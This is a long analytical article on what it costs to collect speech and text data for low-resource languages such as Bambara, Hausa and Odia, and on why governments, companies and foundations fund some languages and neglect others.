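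Power cuts, poor internet connections and unsuitable workspaces slowed the work. To estimate by how much, the lab had three of the transcribers work in its office for a day while senior scientists watched. The transcribers took 26, 30 and 36 hours per hour of audio, or 30 overall. This figure is rough, because they corrected only 45 minutes of speech between them and people may well work faster when watched. Still, most of the time evidently goes on the task itself. Diarra and colleagues attribute that time mainly to small dialect differences and the effort of writing a language that the transcribers don't normally read or write.

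Professional transcription of English typically takes three to six hours per hour of audio, though one review the study cites gives a figure as high as 14. In Jeli-ASR, an earlier Bambara project, ten trained annotators spent a total of 600 hours on ten hours of recordings, or about 60 hours per hour of audio, apparently without machine drafts. Where a language has no writing system, linguists have to transcribe the sounds, which takes 30 to 120 hours per hour of audio.

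Better drafts can greatly reduce the work. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lab fine-tuned its model on 98 hours of corrected transcripts and used the improved version for the drafts. The team then got through 45 hours of audio in about 800 hours of work, which the paper gives as 17 hours of work per hour of audio. Some of the improvement probably came from practice. Even so, the first hundred hours of a dataset are likely to be the most expensive, and a language that already has a usable model has a large advantage over one without.

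### A budget for 500 hours

Most speech recognition models need several hundred hours of training data to be good enough for practical use, so 500 hours is a reasonable target for a new project. The table applies the rates above to 500 hours, assuming ten people work eight-hour days.

| Case | Labour per hour of audio | Labour for 500 hours | Working days for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, professional transcription | 3–6 hours | 1,500–3,000 hours | 19–38 |
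| Bambara, improved drafts | 17 hours | 8,500 hours | 106 |
| Bambara, laboratory | 30 hours | 15,000 hours | 188 |
| Bambara, field | 36 hours | 18,000 hours | 225 |
| Bambara, Jeli-ASR | 60 hours | 30,000 hours | 375 |

At the field rate, the team would need 225 working days, or most of a year. Hiring more people would shorten that, but in a country where few people write the language confidently, there may not be many more to hire.

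Few published sources give prices in money. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) gives two, as a baseline for judging the cost of synthetic speech. One is an internal estimate by CLEAR Global and its partners that human recordings cost more than 100 to 150 US dollars per hour, even in the best case. The other is the NaijaVoices team's figure of more than $600,000 for the "true cost" of its dataset. Dividing that equally between the dataset's three languages implies about $345 per hour of Hausa. A 500-hour dataset would cost $50,000 to $75,000 at the lower price and about $172,500 at the higher one.

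These sums are hard to reconcile with the Bambara labour figures. If a project spent all of $50,000 on 18,000 hours of correction, its university-educated transcribers would earn $2.78 an hour, and nothing would be left for the speakers. Both prices are probably this low because they come mostly from read speech, which needs checking but no transcription. NaijaVoices and CLEAR Global's Nigerian pilot both used read sentences. Transcribing spontaneous Bambara would add $18,000 to the cost for every dollar of hourly pay.

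The prices also omit things a project needs. DeRenzi and colleagues exclude fixed costs such as setting up a recording platform. The Kenyan team found existing platforms unsuitable and built its own app, which crashed often early on, had to support more than 12,000 active users and did not run reliably on older budget phones. Neither price is broken down, so a funder cannot tell how much of it, if any, covers recruiting speakers, including several dialects or checking quality. CLEAR Global's *Building your team* lists roles for a community lead, a language expert, a language-processing specialist, engineers, a data protection specialist and a coordinator. A project needs most of these people whether it records 50 hours or 500, so small datasets will tend to cost more per hour.

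Some languages may need less than 500 hours of speech. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 50, 150 and 250 hours in each of seven languages. These are the word error rates for three of them.

| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Xitsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Tshivenda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% |

At the NaijaVoices price, the last hundred hours would cost about $34,500. Adding them removed about five errors per hundred words in Xitsonga, two in isiXhosa and none in Tshivenda. The training runs were short, and longer ones might benefit more from the extra data. But a funder supporting several languages could sensibly pay for 150 hours of each and test the results before deciding where to record more.

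### Bangladesh and African Next Voices

The government of Bangladesh funded a project, described in *Oral to Web*, that produced about 107 hours of transcribed audio in 40 minority languages, an average of less than three hours each. Many of these languages have little or no written tradition, so speakers could not read out sentences. Instead, 16 fieldworkers presented 77 speakers with a fixed list of 2,224 Bengali words, sentences and conversation prompts, and asked for the equivalents in their own language. Using the same list makes the languages easy to compare, but the translated sentences may follow Bengali more closely than ordinary talk would.

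The fieldwork took 90 days. Recording two speakers of each language took about three days, and another member of the community then checked the results. Ten linguists spent four months transcribing the sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, and six others checked samples of their work. If the ten worked full time, transcription took roughly 60 hours of labour per hour of audio, about the same as for Jeli-ASR. The paper gives no budget.

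The recordings average under three hours per language, from 64 minutes of Gurkhali to almost six hours of Telugu. This is far too little to train a dependable speech recogniser from scratch, and most people wouldn't want to read phonetic transcripts on their phones. But for some of the languages, these may be the last recordings anyone makes. Rengmitcha has about six speakers left, all over 60, and the team recorded two hours of it. A 500-hour dataset would require more than 80 hours from each speaker.

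African Next Voices concentrated on fewer and much larger languages. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That would be about $244 per hour, between the two published prices. The full cost must be higher, because Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) mention additional funding from Meta. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta has supported several such collections while building its own multilingual recogniser.

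| Part of African Next Voices | Languages | Hours | Speakers | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5 | about 3,000 | 4,777 | three-quarters spontaneous, one-quarter read |
| South Africa | 7 | about 3,000 | 2,353 | spontaneous and read |
| Mali (a later addition) | 1 | 612 | 512 | spontaneous |

Totals like these can include different things. The Malian part consists of 612 hours of RobotsMali's Bambara recordings, of which 423 remained after software removed silence and inaudible speech. People had corrected the transcripts for 159 of those hours at the time of release. Another 212 had only machine transcripts, and the remaining 52 consisted of fragments shorter than a second. For a developer who needs human-checked transcripts, the dataset is about a quarter of its advertised size, and each usable hour costs nearly four times as much as a recorded one. The South African team,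 by contrast, included only recordings whose transcripts had passed a final review.

### Consent, pay and the choice of speakers

CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* is a public playbook that draws on the organisation's work in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic. Much of it is about how to treat the people who record.

CLEAR Global's *Informed consent* sets out two steps for consent. Contributors accept general terms and a privacy policy when they register, and must accept a separate form before they record. The form explains how the organisation will use and review their voice data, and how they can withdraw. They can ask for deletion at any time. CLEAR Global's *Legal issues* adds that they keep the right to be credited and to object to harmful changes to their recordings.

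Deleting a recording is much less effective once it has been published. CLEAR Global can remove a recording from its own servers, but it has no practical way to retrieve copies developers have already downloaded. The South African team's ethical use statement restricts voice cloning, but the recordings' licence allows use for any purpose, so the restriction may be hard to enforce. Consent forms should explain these limits before anyone starts recording.

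Fraud checks can make people less willing to take part. The South African project required identity documents and facial verification to reduce false applications. In Kenya, many participants were uncomfortable giving even an ID or phone number, and some doubted the project's intentions. Wanzare and colleagues credit local mobilisers, often respected community figures, with winning people over. Their time is another cost that is easily left out of a price per hour.

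CLEAR Global's *Recognition* recommends a points system in which contributors earn certificates and, above certain thresholds, money. It also suggests giving them mobile data, since recording and uploading speech can use a lot of it. The playbook gives no rates. Its model suits volunteers who want recognition or experience, as many of the translators in CLEAR Global's network do, but someone who gives up a day's work would probably prefer a wage. The Kenyan project paid its contributors but still had problems because many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Marivate and colleagues varied their rates by language, according to what it took to engage speakers of each.

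Which speakers to recruit depends on what the data is for. CLEAR Global's *Identifying contributor profiles* advises matching their dialect to the project's goal. For speech recognition, CLEAR Global wanted many dialects and backgrounds, and asked each speaker for their dialect, age, gender and education so that later users of the data could see which groups were missing. For the voice of the Hajiya chatbot, it wanted a single speaker who sounded like a respected middle-aged woman from north-east Nigeria, and it chose voice artists to match.

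Larger projects have struggled to record a broad range of speakers. The Kenyan team set quotas of 50% for each sex and at least 15% for each age group, but recruited too few people over 50 and, in some areas, too few women. Its Kalenjin recordings cover two dialect groups that account for 60% to 70% of speakers. The South African isiNdebele data includes no speakers aged 50 or over. Recordings of the smaller South African languages also came from fewer people. For Tshivenda, 104 speakers recorded about two and a half hours each, compared with one hour each for 482 isiZulu speakers.

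RobotsMali deliberately limited the variety in its recordings because uniform data makes training simpler. It recorded in southern Mali, relatively close to the capital, asked speakers to avoid French, and favoured quiet surroundings. Diarra and colleagues later compared a model trained on this data with one trained on everyday speech. On a test set that included street interviews and radio, the model trained on the cleaner data had the lower word error rate (36.1% against 39.4%), but native speakers who examined the transcripts judged the model trained on everyday speech slightly more robust.

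## Why some languages attract investment and others do not

Most small-language communities cannot pay for a 500-hour speech dataset themselves, so they depend on governments, companies and foundations, which have put most of their effort into a few languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, and used archived copies of the site from 2020 to 2025 to track changes.

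### The pattern across 6,003 languages

Economists measure inequality of income with the Gini coefficient, and Occhini and colleagues applied it to languages. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and datasets, and close to 1 if one language has nearly all of them:

Gini coefficient = average difference between two languages' counts ÷ (2 × average count)

The coefficient was 0.910, the same as if 9% of languages shared all the models and datasets equally and the other 91% had none. This understates the inequality, because developers often tag one multilingual model with dozens or hundreds of languages. When the team counted only models and datasets made for a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966, equivalent to 3.4% of languages sharing everything equally.

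The number of speakers only partly explains why some languages attract more investment than others. Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, it accounted for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models, and Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model.

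When the team ranked languages by their number of models, the counts fell steadily until about rank 116, near Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, and much faster after that. A tenfold drop in rank means about eight times fewer models above that point, as between 10th and 100th place, and almost 50 times fewer below it. Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and government offices that use them. The team located the break statistically and then looked at which languages lay on either side, so the finding shows a correlation between state backing and AI development, not that one causes the other.

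Counts of uploads to Hugging Face measure how much work has gone into a language, not how good the models are, and they leave out the closed models that most people use. Occhini and colleagues therefore also searched computational linguistics papers for benchmarks. Beyond about rank 196, a language was more likely to have no benchmark than to have one. The search covered only one archive and will have missed some benchmarks, but it suggests that they are similarly concentrated.

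### What speakers can spend

A company that expects to earn money from a language will care about its speakers' incomes as well as their number. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compared number of speakers and economic weight as predictors of how many research papers mention a language. It estimated economic weight by giving each language a share of national GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. For example, Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This method overstates the economic weight of any language whose speakers are poorer than the national average.

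A language's economic weight predicted the number of papers about it clearly better than its number of speakers did, although economic weight and speaker numbers are closely related. For example, Blasi and colleagues found 25 studies of translation from German into English but only two from Bengali, which has far more speakers.

Research papers are a rough guide to commercial investment, because companies do not publish everything they build. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how well nine finished models played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. All seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, tended to score higher in languages with more economic weight, though the relationship was statistically significant for only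 two. The two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, showed no such relationship. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 92.0 out of 100 in Maltese and 91.8 in English.

So a small market does not necessarily mean a bad model. But Maltese is an official language of a rich country and of the EU, and the test included no language of sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, so it is weak evidence about Chittagonian. The team also tested each language only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

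Low incomes matter more because the same service often costs more in a smaller language. Developers usually pay by the token, and a sentence in a smaller language takes more tokens. Hakimov and colleagues found that the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run in Irish as in English and achieved 58% of its English score. Irish speakers can switch to English, but a farmer who speaks only a poorly supported language has no easy alternative to the worse product, and less money to pay for it.

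Purchasing power also does not explain some of the pattern. Occhini and colleagues found at least one model for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. Companies can already reach most speakers of Indigenous languages in the two richer countries through English, so they gain few customers by adding another language. They can likewise reach most Breton speakers through French, yet Breton is comparatively well supplied, so the money for it must come from something other than sales.

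### Official status and schooling

Public institutions are the most likely explanation for investment in many European languages. Finnish and several Saami languages of northern Europe have unusually many models for their number of speakers, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the EU's support for minority languages. Official status also helps indirectly, because schools produce readers and writers, government offices produce translated documents, and universities train linguists who can check data. These benefits take decades to develop, so a newly official language will not have the advantages of Icelandic.

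States can also direct effort away from a language. Wu Chinese, spoken around Shanghai, has about 80 million speakers but only ten models. Occhini and colleagues suggest that developers prefer standard varieties with more prestige, such as Mandarin and Modern Standard Arabic, because they expect these varieties to be useful to more people. Moroccan Arabic is passed over in the same way, although more than 90% of Moroccans speak it.

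How much official status itself matters is less clear. When Occhini and colleagues tried to predict the number of models for each language from many characteristics at once, the significant predictors included the volume of existing text and speech, the number of speakers and whether the language had a Bible translation, but not institutional status. Status may matter mainly because it leads people to produce text. If so, a government that declares a language official but doesn't teach or publish in it can expect little improvement in AI for that language.

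Some languages have models because enthusiasts and academics are interested in them. Latin and Ancient Greek have many models despite having no native speakers, partly because their texts are out of copyright. In 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no translator, Microsoft released one for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*.

### The wider cost of supporting a language

Training data is only part of what a company pays for when it adds a language to a product. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* that once a social media platform can recognise a language, users will reasonably expect it to moderate posts, detect abuse and enforce its rules in that language too. This requires annotators and lawyers as well as engineers, and coordinating them can take more work than the technical tasks. If the language brings in no clear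 revenue, the company has a reason not to recognise it at all.

Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers. When Dent and colleagues typed a sentence of it into Google Translate, the site identified it as Bambara and produced nonsense. Users can correct a wrong guess from a menu, but the menu lists only languages that Google fully supports, such as Haitian Creole and French, so they cannot mark the sentence as Louisiana Creole. Google could presumably add a label for the language without promising to translate it. Speakers could then label their own text, which would help anyone who later wanted to collect it.

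Dent and colleagues base this argument on experience and examples, and give no figures for what companies spend. The argument also fits platforms better than chatbots. A platform has to decide which languages to list in its menus, but a chatbot may answer in a language its developer never decided to support. The developer then avoids much of the cost, but may not have had anyone check whether the model gives safe medical advice in that language.

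### Data and tools that depend on each other

Developers need text to build speech recognition, which in turn makes text cheaper to collect, and both tasks depend on software that can identify the language. Dent and colleagues call this a deadlock for small languages, because each part depends on progress in the others. Radio stations hold enough recordings to help many languages a great deal, but developers can hardly use them without transcripts and language labels.

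RobotsMali roughly halved its transcription labour once it had a better Bambara model. But somebody has to pay for the slow early work before such a model exists, and a company choosing between Bambara and French can avoid that cost by choosing French.

Occhini and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback is widening the gap between languages. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained 4.15 on average. These figures don't establish that the gap is widening in relative terms, because a language that goes from ten models to 14 has grown by 40%, which may well be faster than English. The same languages do stay at the top year after year, as a self-reinforcing cycle would predict, but lasting differences in wealth or schooling could also explain this.

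The cycle is also easier to break for some tasks. Blasi and colleagues found steady progress across many languages in predicting word endings, which requires only small, carefully checked datasets. Linguists around the world contributed data in return for co-authorship. The same approach has worked less well for translation and speech synthesis, which need more data and computing power and therefore more money.

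### Who pays for a public good

Even when a dataset would be worth more than it costs, there may be nobody willing to pay for it. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Openly licensed language data meets both conditions.

Suppose 500 hours of speech cost $172,500, the higher of the two estimates in the previous section, and six companies would each earn an extra $50,000 from having it. Together they would earn an extra $300,000, so the dataset is worth making. But any company that paid for it alone would lose $122,500. If all six shared the cost, each would pay $28,750 and gain $21,250, but each would gain more by letting the other five pay. Unless someone organises them, the dataset will probably not be made.

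A company can avoid this problem by keeping its data closed, but its rivals must then pay for the same recordings again or go without. A very large company may find it worthwhile to pay for data even if others use it. According to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), Google has been funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India through Project Vaani. At $100 an hour, the low end of published estimates, that would cost $15 million. India has hundreds of millions of potential Google users, so the company can hope to recover that money through its own products. It could not expect to do so with Tjwao, one of southern Africa's smallest languages.

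Researchers face a similar problem. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages received no more citations than those covering fewer. A linguist who spends three years building a dataset for five languages may greatly help the rest of the field but get little professional credit.

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that Europe's smaller languages need public funding because market incentives will not produce equal treatment. However, they also found that two commercial models already perform well in those languages, which complicates their argument. The case for public funding is stronger where a government wants models it can run and inspect itself, or where a language has no state or large company supporting it.

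### Which languages to fund first

A funder that accepts this argument still has to choose. Blasi and colleagues offer a formula for how much weight to give each language:

weight of a language = (its speakers)^τ ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all languages)

If τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, so Nigerian Pidgin gets 425 times the weight of Breton. The priorities for further work then include Mandarin and Hindi, because even small improvements would reach so many people. If τ is 0, every language counts equally, however few people speak it, which favours very small languages such as Warlpiri in Australia. A compromise between the two favours languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba. The formula leaves out income, which is the main difference from commercial demand.

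Occhini and colleagues built a readiness index, EQUATE, to show where a project is likely to succeed, which these weights do not. It combines 29 characteristics of a language in three groups: AI resources such as text and existing models, digital infrastructure such as internet speed, and social and economic conditions such as schooling. The index takes the geometric mean of the three group scores, so strength in one group cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63. The index then lowers the score if certain yes-or-no conditions are not met.

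By this measure, more than a thousand languages that are not yet well served have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models or tools, and most of those are in Africa and Asia. These results are probably the most useful ones for a funder, because they suggest where modest grants could produce working language tools.

The exact rankings are less reliable. The team set the weights from surveys of 28 language-technology experts and 20 experts in how people adopt technology, and only one respondent in each survey had an African affiliation. The team filled in missing regional data with an average from the rest of the country or a value from a country at a similar level of development. The score for a small language in a poor district can therefore overstate its speakers' internet access. As Occhini and colleagues acknowledge, the readiness scores also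 don't measure demand for the technology, so funders still have to ask speakers whether they want it.

### State programmes

Governments have the most obvious reason to pay for open data, because they can take into account benefits to schools and public services that no company could charge for, but they mostly spend on languages they already recognise.

Spain's government announced a plan in 2022 to spend €1.1 billion of public money on Spanish and co-official languages such as Basque, Catalan and Galician. The smaller languages will get much less than that total, because it also covers Spanish, already one of the best-resourced languages in the world. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, announced a budget of €37.4 million in 2025, including €20.6 million from the EU. It aims to build open models for at least the 24 official EU languages. Divided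 equally, the budget is at most about €1.6 million per language, which has to cover model training as well as data.

Iceland's five-year programme is closer to what a small language needs, because it concentrated on one language and paid for shared foundations that companies could build on. Few governments could repeat this for every language in their country. India has about 456 living languages, and Bhashini, the government's translation and speech programme, has concentrated on the 22 listed in the constitution. That list includes Maithili, which may help explain its place near the break at rank 116, but not Bhojpuri, a neighbouring language with tens of millions of speakers.

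### LINGUA Africa

Foundations and technology companies pay for much of the work on languages that lack this kind of state support. The sums were small at first. The Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped set up, started in 2020 with $4 million for datasets in agriculture, health and languages combined. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African researchers, invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) lists Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development agencies among the hub's backers.

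LINGUA Africa followed later in the year, with money and computing from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), it drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. The organisers chose 26, or about 3%. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the number of applicants suggests that a shortage of willing people is not the main obstacle.

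Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggested these maximum grants, with room for exceptions:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Building models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Putting technology to use in a sector such as health | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The organisers did not publish a total. If all 26 projects had received the largest suggested cash grant, the total would have been $6.5 million, but the real figure is probably well below that. Some winners received no cash, since the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* describes some awards as "compute only". The credits are for Microsoft's and Google's own cloud services, so winners can use them to train models but not to pay transcribers.

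Data creation gets the smallest grants, although it is the work least likely to attract other investors. At the prices in the previous section, $50,000 would buy between about 145 and 500 hours of read speech, or far fewer hours of transcribed conversation. Larger grants for applications make it more likely that somebody will use the results, but they also shape what the data contains. Ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine, so models may end up with a better vocabulary for medicine than for everyday subjects such as sport and family life.

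The winning projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, which Microsoft says have more than 500 million speakers combined. Some, such as Tjwao and Doma, have very few speakers. Swahili, Chichewa and Dholuo each appear in five projects, but only one project lists Igbo and none lists Nigerian Pidgin. Languages with established research groups have an advantage here too, because each project needs a capable applicant.

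The funders deal with the public-good problem by paying for the resources and requiring all the projects to release them under open licences, so everyone can use them, including Microsoft and Google. A similar Microsoft programme in Europe covers 16 languages and dialects. According to Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*, they include Icelandic, Basque and Maltese, which already have state support, and Ladino, which has much less.

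### The Gates coalition

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a much larger coalition. Its 60 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Several governments and public agencies also signed, including Bhashini and Senegal's telecommunications ministry. Regional developers such as Sarvam in India and Lelapa in South Africa signed too. Meta, which has funded several speech collections, is not on the list.

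In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories set a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. They commit to working on open language data, benchmarks to track progress, models and applications that any developer can use, and safeguards for privacy and consent. They describe the data as a public good and call on governments and other funders to invest in it.

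They did not pledge a specific sum. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money is for health, education and farming, and nobody has announced how much will go to language data. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) leaves the coalition's structure, governance and programme of work to be decided over the following year. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that a secretariat would track what each signatory had promised, and that the foundation might nudge partners to fill the larger gaps.

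A secretariat could help with the free-rider problem, because companies are more willing to pay if they can see that others are paying too. The promises have to be specific enough to check, such as 300 hours of transcribed Igbo by 2028 rather than "support for African languages". CODI (2026), itself a signatory, has called for follow-through. It wants developers to test their systems on low-resource languages and funders to treat language as core infrastructure.

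The goal also doesn't define what counts as being able to use AI in a language. A company could add a language to its menu and count all its speakers towards the goal, even if the system gets every fourth word wrong. The promised benchmarks could prevent this if the coalition sets a minimum standard before it starts counting. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged to Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

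Because the target counts people, it favours languages with many speakers. The figure of 3.4 billion matches the combined number of speakers in classes 0 to 3 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, though this may be a coincidence. If those are roughly the people the coalition has in mind, the 47 languages in classes 2 and 3, which include Indonesian and Zulu, would cover 1.4 billion of them, or two-fifths of the goal. The other two billion speak more than 2,400 languages. Reaching them would mean paying for hundreds of languages with almost no data, each adding fewer people than the last.

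## The case that local data gives regional developers an edge

Regional developers see an opportunity in languages that global companies have little reason to add. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe how Sunbird AI, a research group in Uganda, built models for that country's languages. They argue that centralised teams offer only "patchy support" for a few of the world's languages, and that a team living in a region can cover its languages more efficiently.

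Writing for the Tech for Good Institute, a Southeast Asian think tank, in September 2025, Kampman and Lovenia call the region's linguistic diversity a "strategic asset" and ask policymakers to treat local language data as "critical infrastructure". They also point out that regional teams are small. SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages from Singapore's national AI programme, had 31 authors, while Google's Gemini had 3,295 contributors. A team of 31 cannot beat Google by doing the same work, so it needs something Google lacks.

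### The argument in four steps

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Regional developers can rent computing power and download good models and training methods. They cannot download local speech and text that nobody has collected yet.
2. A little data makes a large difference in a language that has almost none.
3. People start using the resulting product, and their conversations and corrections supply more local data.
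4. The better product attracts more users, so the developer that started first stays ahead.

The first two steps come mainly from people who build regional models. The last two apply a more general argument about data, which economists have studied for other products.

There is good evidence that regional developers can obtain the models and computing power. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that the developers of SEA-LION, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, the best-known Southeast Asian models, all started from open-weight models. The computing can also be cheap. Sunbird AI trained its larger model on Ugandan text for about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that run cost about $200, roughly the price of one or two hours of recorded speech. The estimate leaves out trial runs, later training stages and salaries, but it suggests why a regional developer might worry more about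 data than about chips.

### What 100 more hours are worth

Another Sunbird AI study gives numbers for the second step. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The word error rate fell from 10.9% at 100 hours to 9.8% at 200 and 7.1% at about 1,400. From 50 hours upwards, the results roughly fit a power law, which the paper itself does not give:

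word error rate ≈ 22.8% × (hours of speech)^−0.16

This is what the curve implies for two developers who each add 100 hours.

| Hours at the start | Error rate before | Error rate after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.22% | 5.21% | 0.16% |

The same recordings remove more than 100 times as many errors for the smaller developer. The second row is only an illustration, because it extends the curve far beyond the 1,400 hours that Sunbird AI tested.

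The benefit of additional data also varies between languages. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), going from 100 to 200 hours of Luganda speech reduced one model's error rate only from 42.8% to 40.5%, whereas Swahili kept improving steadily up to 400 hours. Text shows a similar overall pattern. In *M-GATE* (2026), Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in that share went with a similar improvement in translation.

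However, diminishing returns also help anyone trying to catch up. A newcomer with 200 hours of Kinyarwanda, a seventh of the full dataset, has an error rate only 2.7 percentage points higher than a developer with all of it. And a global company with 10,000 hours of English would gain as much from its first 100 hours of Kinyarwanda as a local developer would, perhaps more if it starts with a better model. The second step therefore explains why a small developer can enter the market, but not why a larger one would stay out, unless the larger one sees too little money in the language or cannot get the data.

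### When data gives a lasting advantage

In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright discuss products that improve as people use them, including chatbots and speech recognition. They conclude that a large stock of data often gives less protection than its owner expects. It gives strong protection only if the data adds a lot of value and keeps that value over time, and if rivals lack good substitutes and can't copy the resulting improvements by looking at the product. In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), they also use a formal model to show that a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve.

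A company can lose the advantage its data gives it when methods change, as happened in speech recognition. Dragon, once the most popular dictation software, learned each user's voice and became more accurate with use. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could understand new speakers with little or no preparation. Many companies could then offer good speech recognition, and the data Dragon had accumulated no longer mattered much.

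Two of their other points favour regional developers. First, small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal when mistakes are dangerous. A nurse may find a transcription system useless at a 10% error rate but helpful at 3%, so the last improvements could be the most valuable even though they take the most data. Second, a huge dataset may lack the kind of data a product needs. The founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email, argued that Google's stores of mail and calendars contained no examples of a software agent negotiating with a person. Similarly, a general-purpose developer with trillions of words may have almost no conversations between Acholi-speaking farmers and agricultural advisers.

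*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the premise that data, like public goods, is non-rival, so one firm's use leaves no less for others. A firm can still keep its recordings secret, and may do so for fear that competitors would use them to replace it. Jones and Tonetti observe that machine learning methods are largely public while firms keep the data private, which is close to the first step of the regional developers' argument.

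Their simple model also shows how strong the loop between use and data might be:

output = data^η × labour

The exponent η measures how much data matters, and each unit of output generates more data. If firms do not share data, a developer's output is then proportional to labour^(1/(1−η)). Suppose one developer employs 10% more labour than another. If η is 0.1, it produces about 11% more, so the feedback loop between output and data adds only one percentage point to its lead. If η is 0.5, it produces 21% more. Almost any product that learns from its users has such a loop, but the loop builds a large lead only where data matters a great deal.

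For local data to give a regional developer an edge, it must make the product clearly better, rivals must have no easy substitute, and more data must keep improving the product. Researchers can test the first condition by benchmarking regional and general-purpose models in the same language, and the second by looking for other archives, recordings and synthetic data that rivals could use instead. They can only partly test the third. Experiments like the Kinyarwanda one show how accuracy changes with the amount of data, but outsiders can rarely see what a company learns from its customers. Revenue is a poor measure of this because it also depends on prices, marketing and government contracts.

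### A tokeniser fitted to the language

Local text can improve a product even before a model is trained on it. A developer can use it to build a tokeniser, the software that splits writing into tokens, so that common local words get their own tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared tokenisers on 2,009 sentences that translators had put into the languages of India. Odia, an eastern Indian language with its own script, needed 5.58 times as many tokens as English on DeepSeek's tokeniser, but only 1.43 times as many on the one Sarvam built for its 105B model.

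Their example is a customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At peak times in November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the English service would cost $24 a month for input and $48 for output, a total of $72, or about 6,800 rupees. The same chats in Odia would cost 5.58 times as much.

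| Language | DeepSeek: tokens per chat | DeepSeek: rupees per month | Sarvam 105B: tokens per chat | Sarvam 105B: rupees per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,200 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Hindi | 3,372 | 19,100 | 1,572 | 4,700 |
| Odia | 6,696 | 37,900 | 1,716 | 5,100 |

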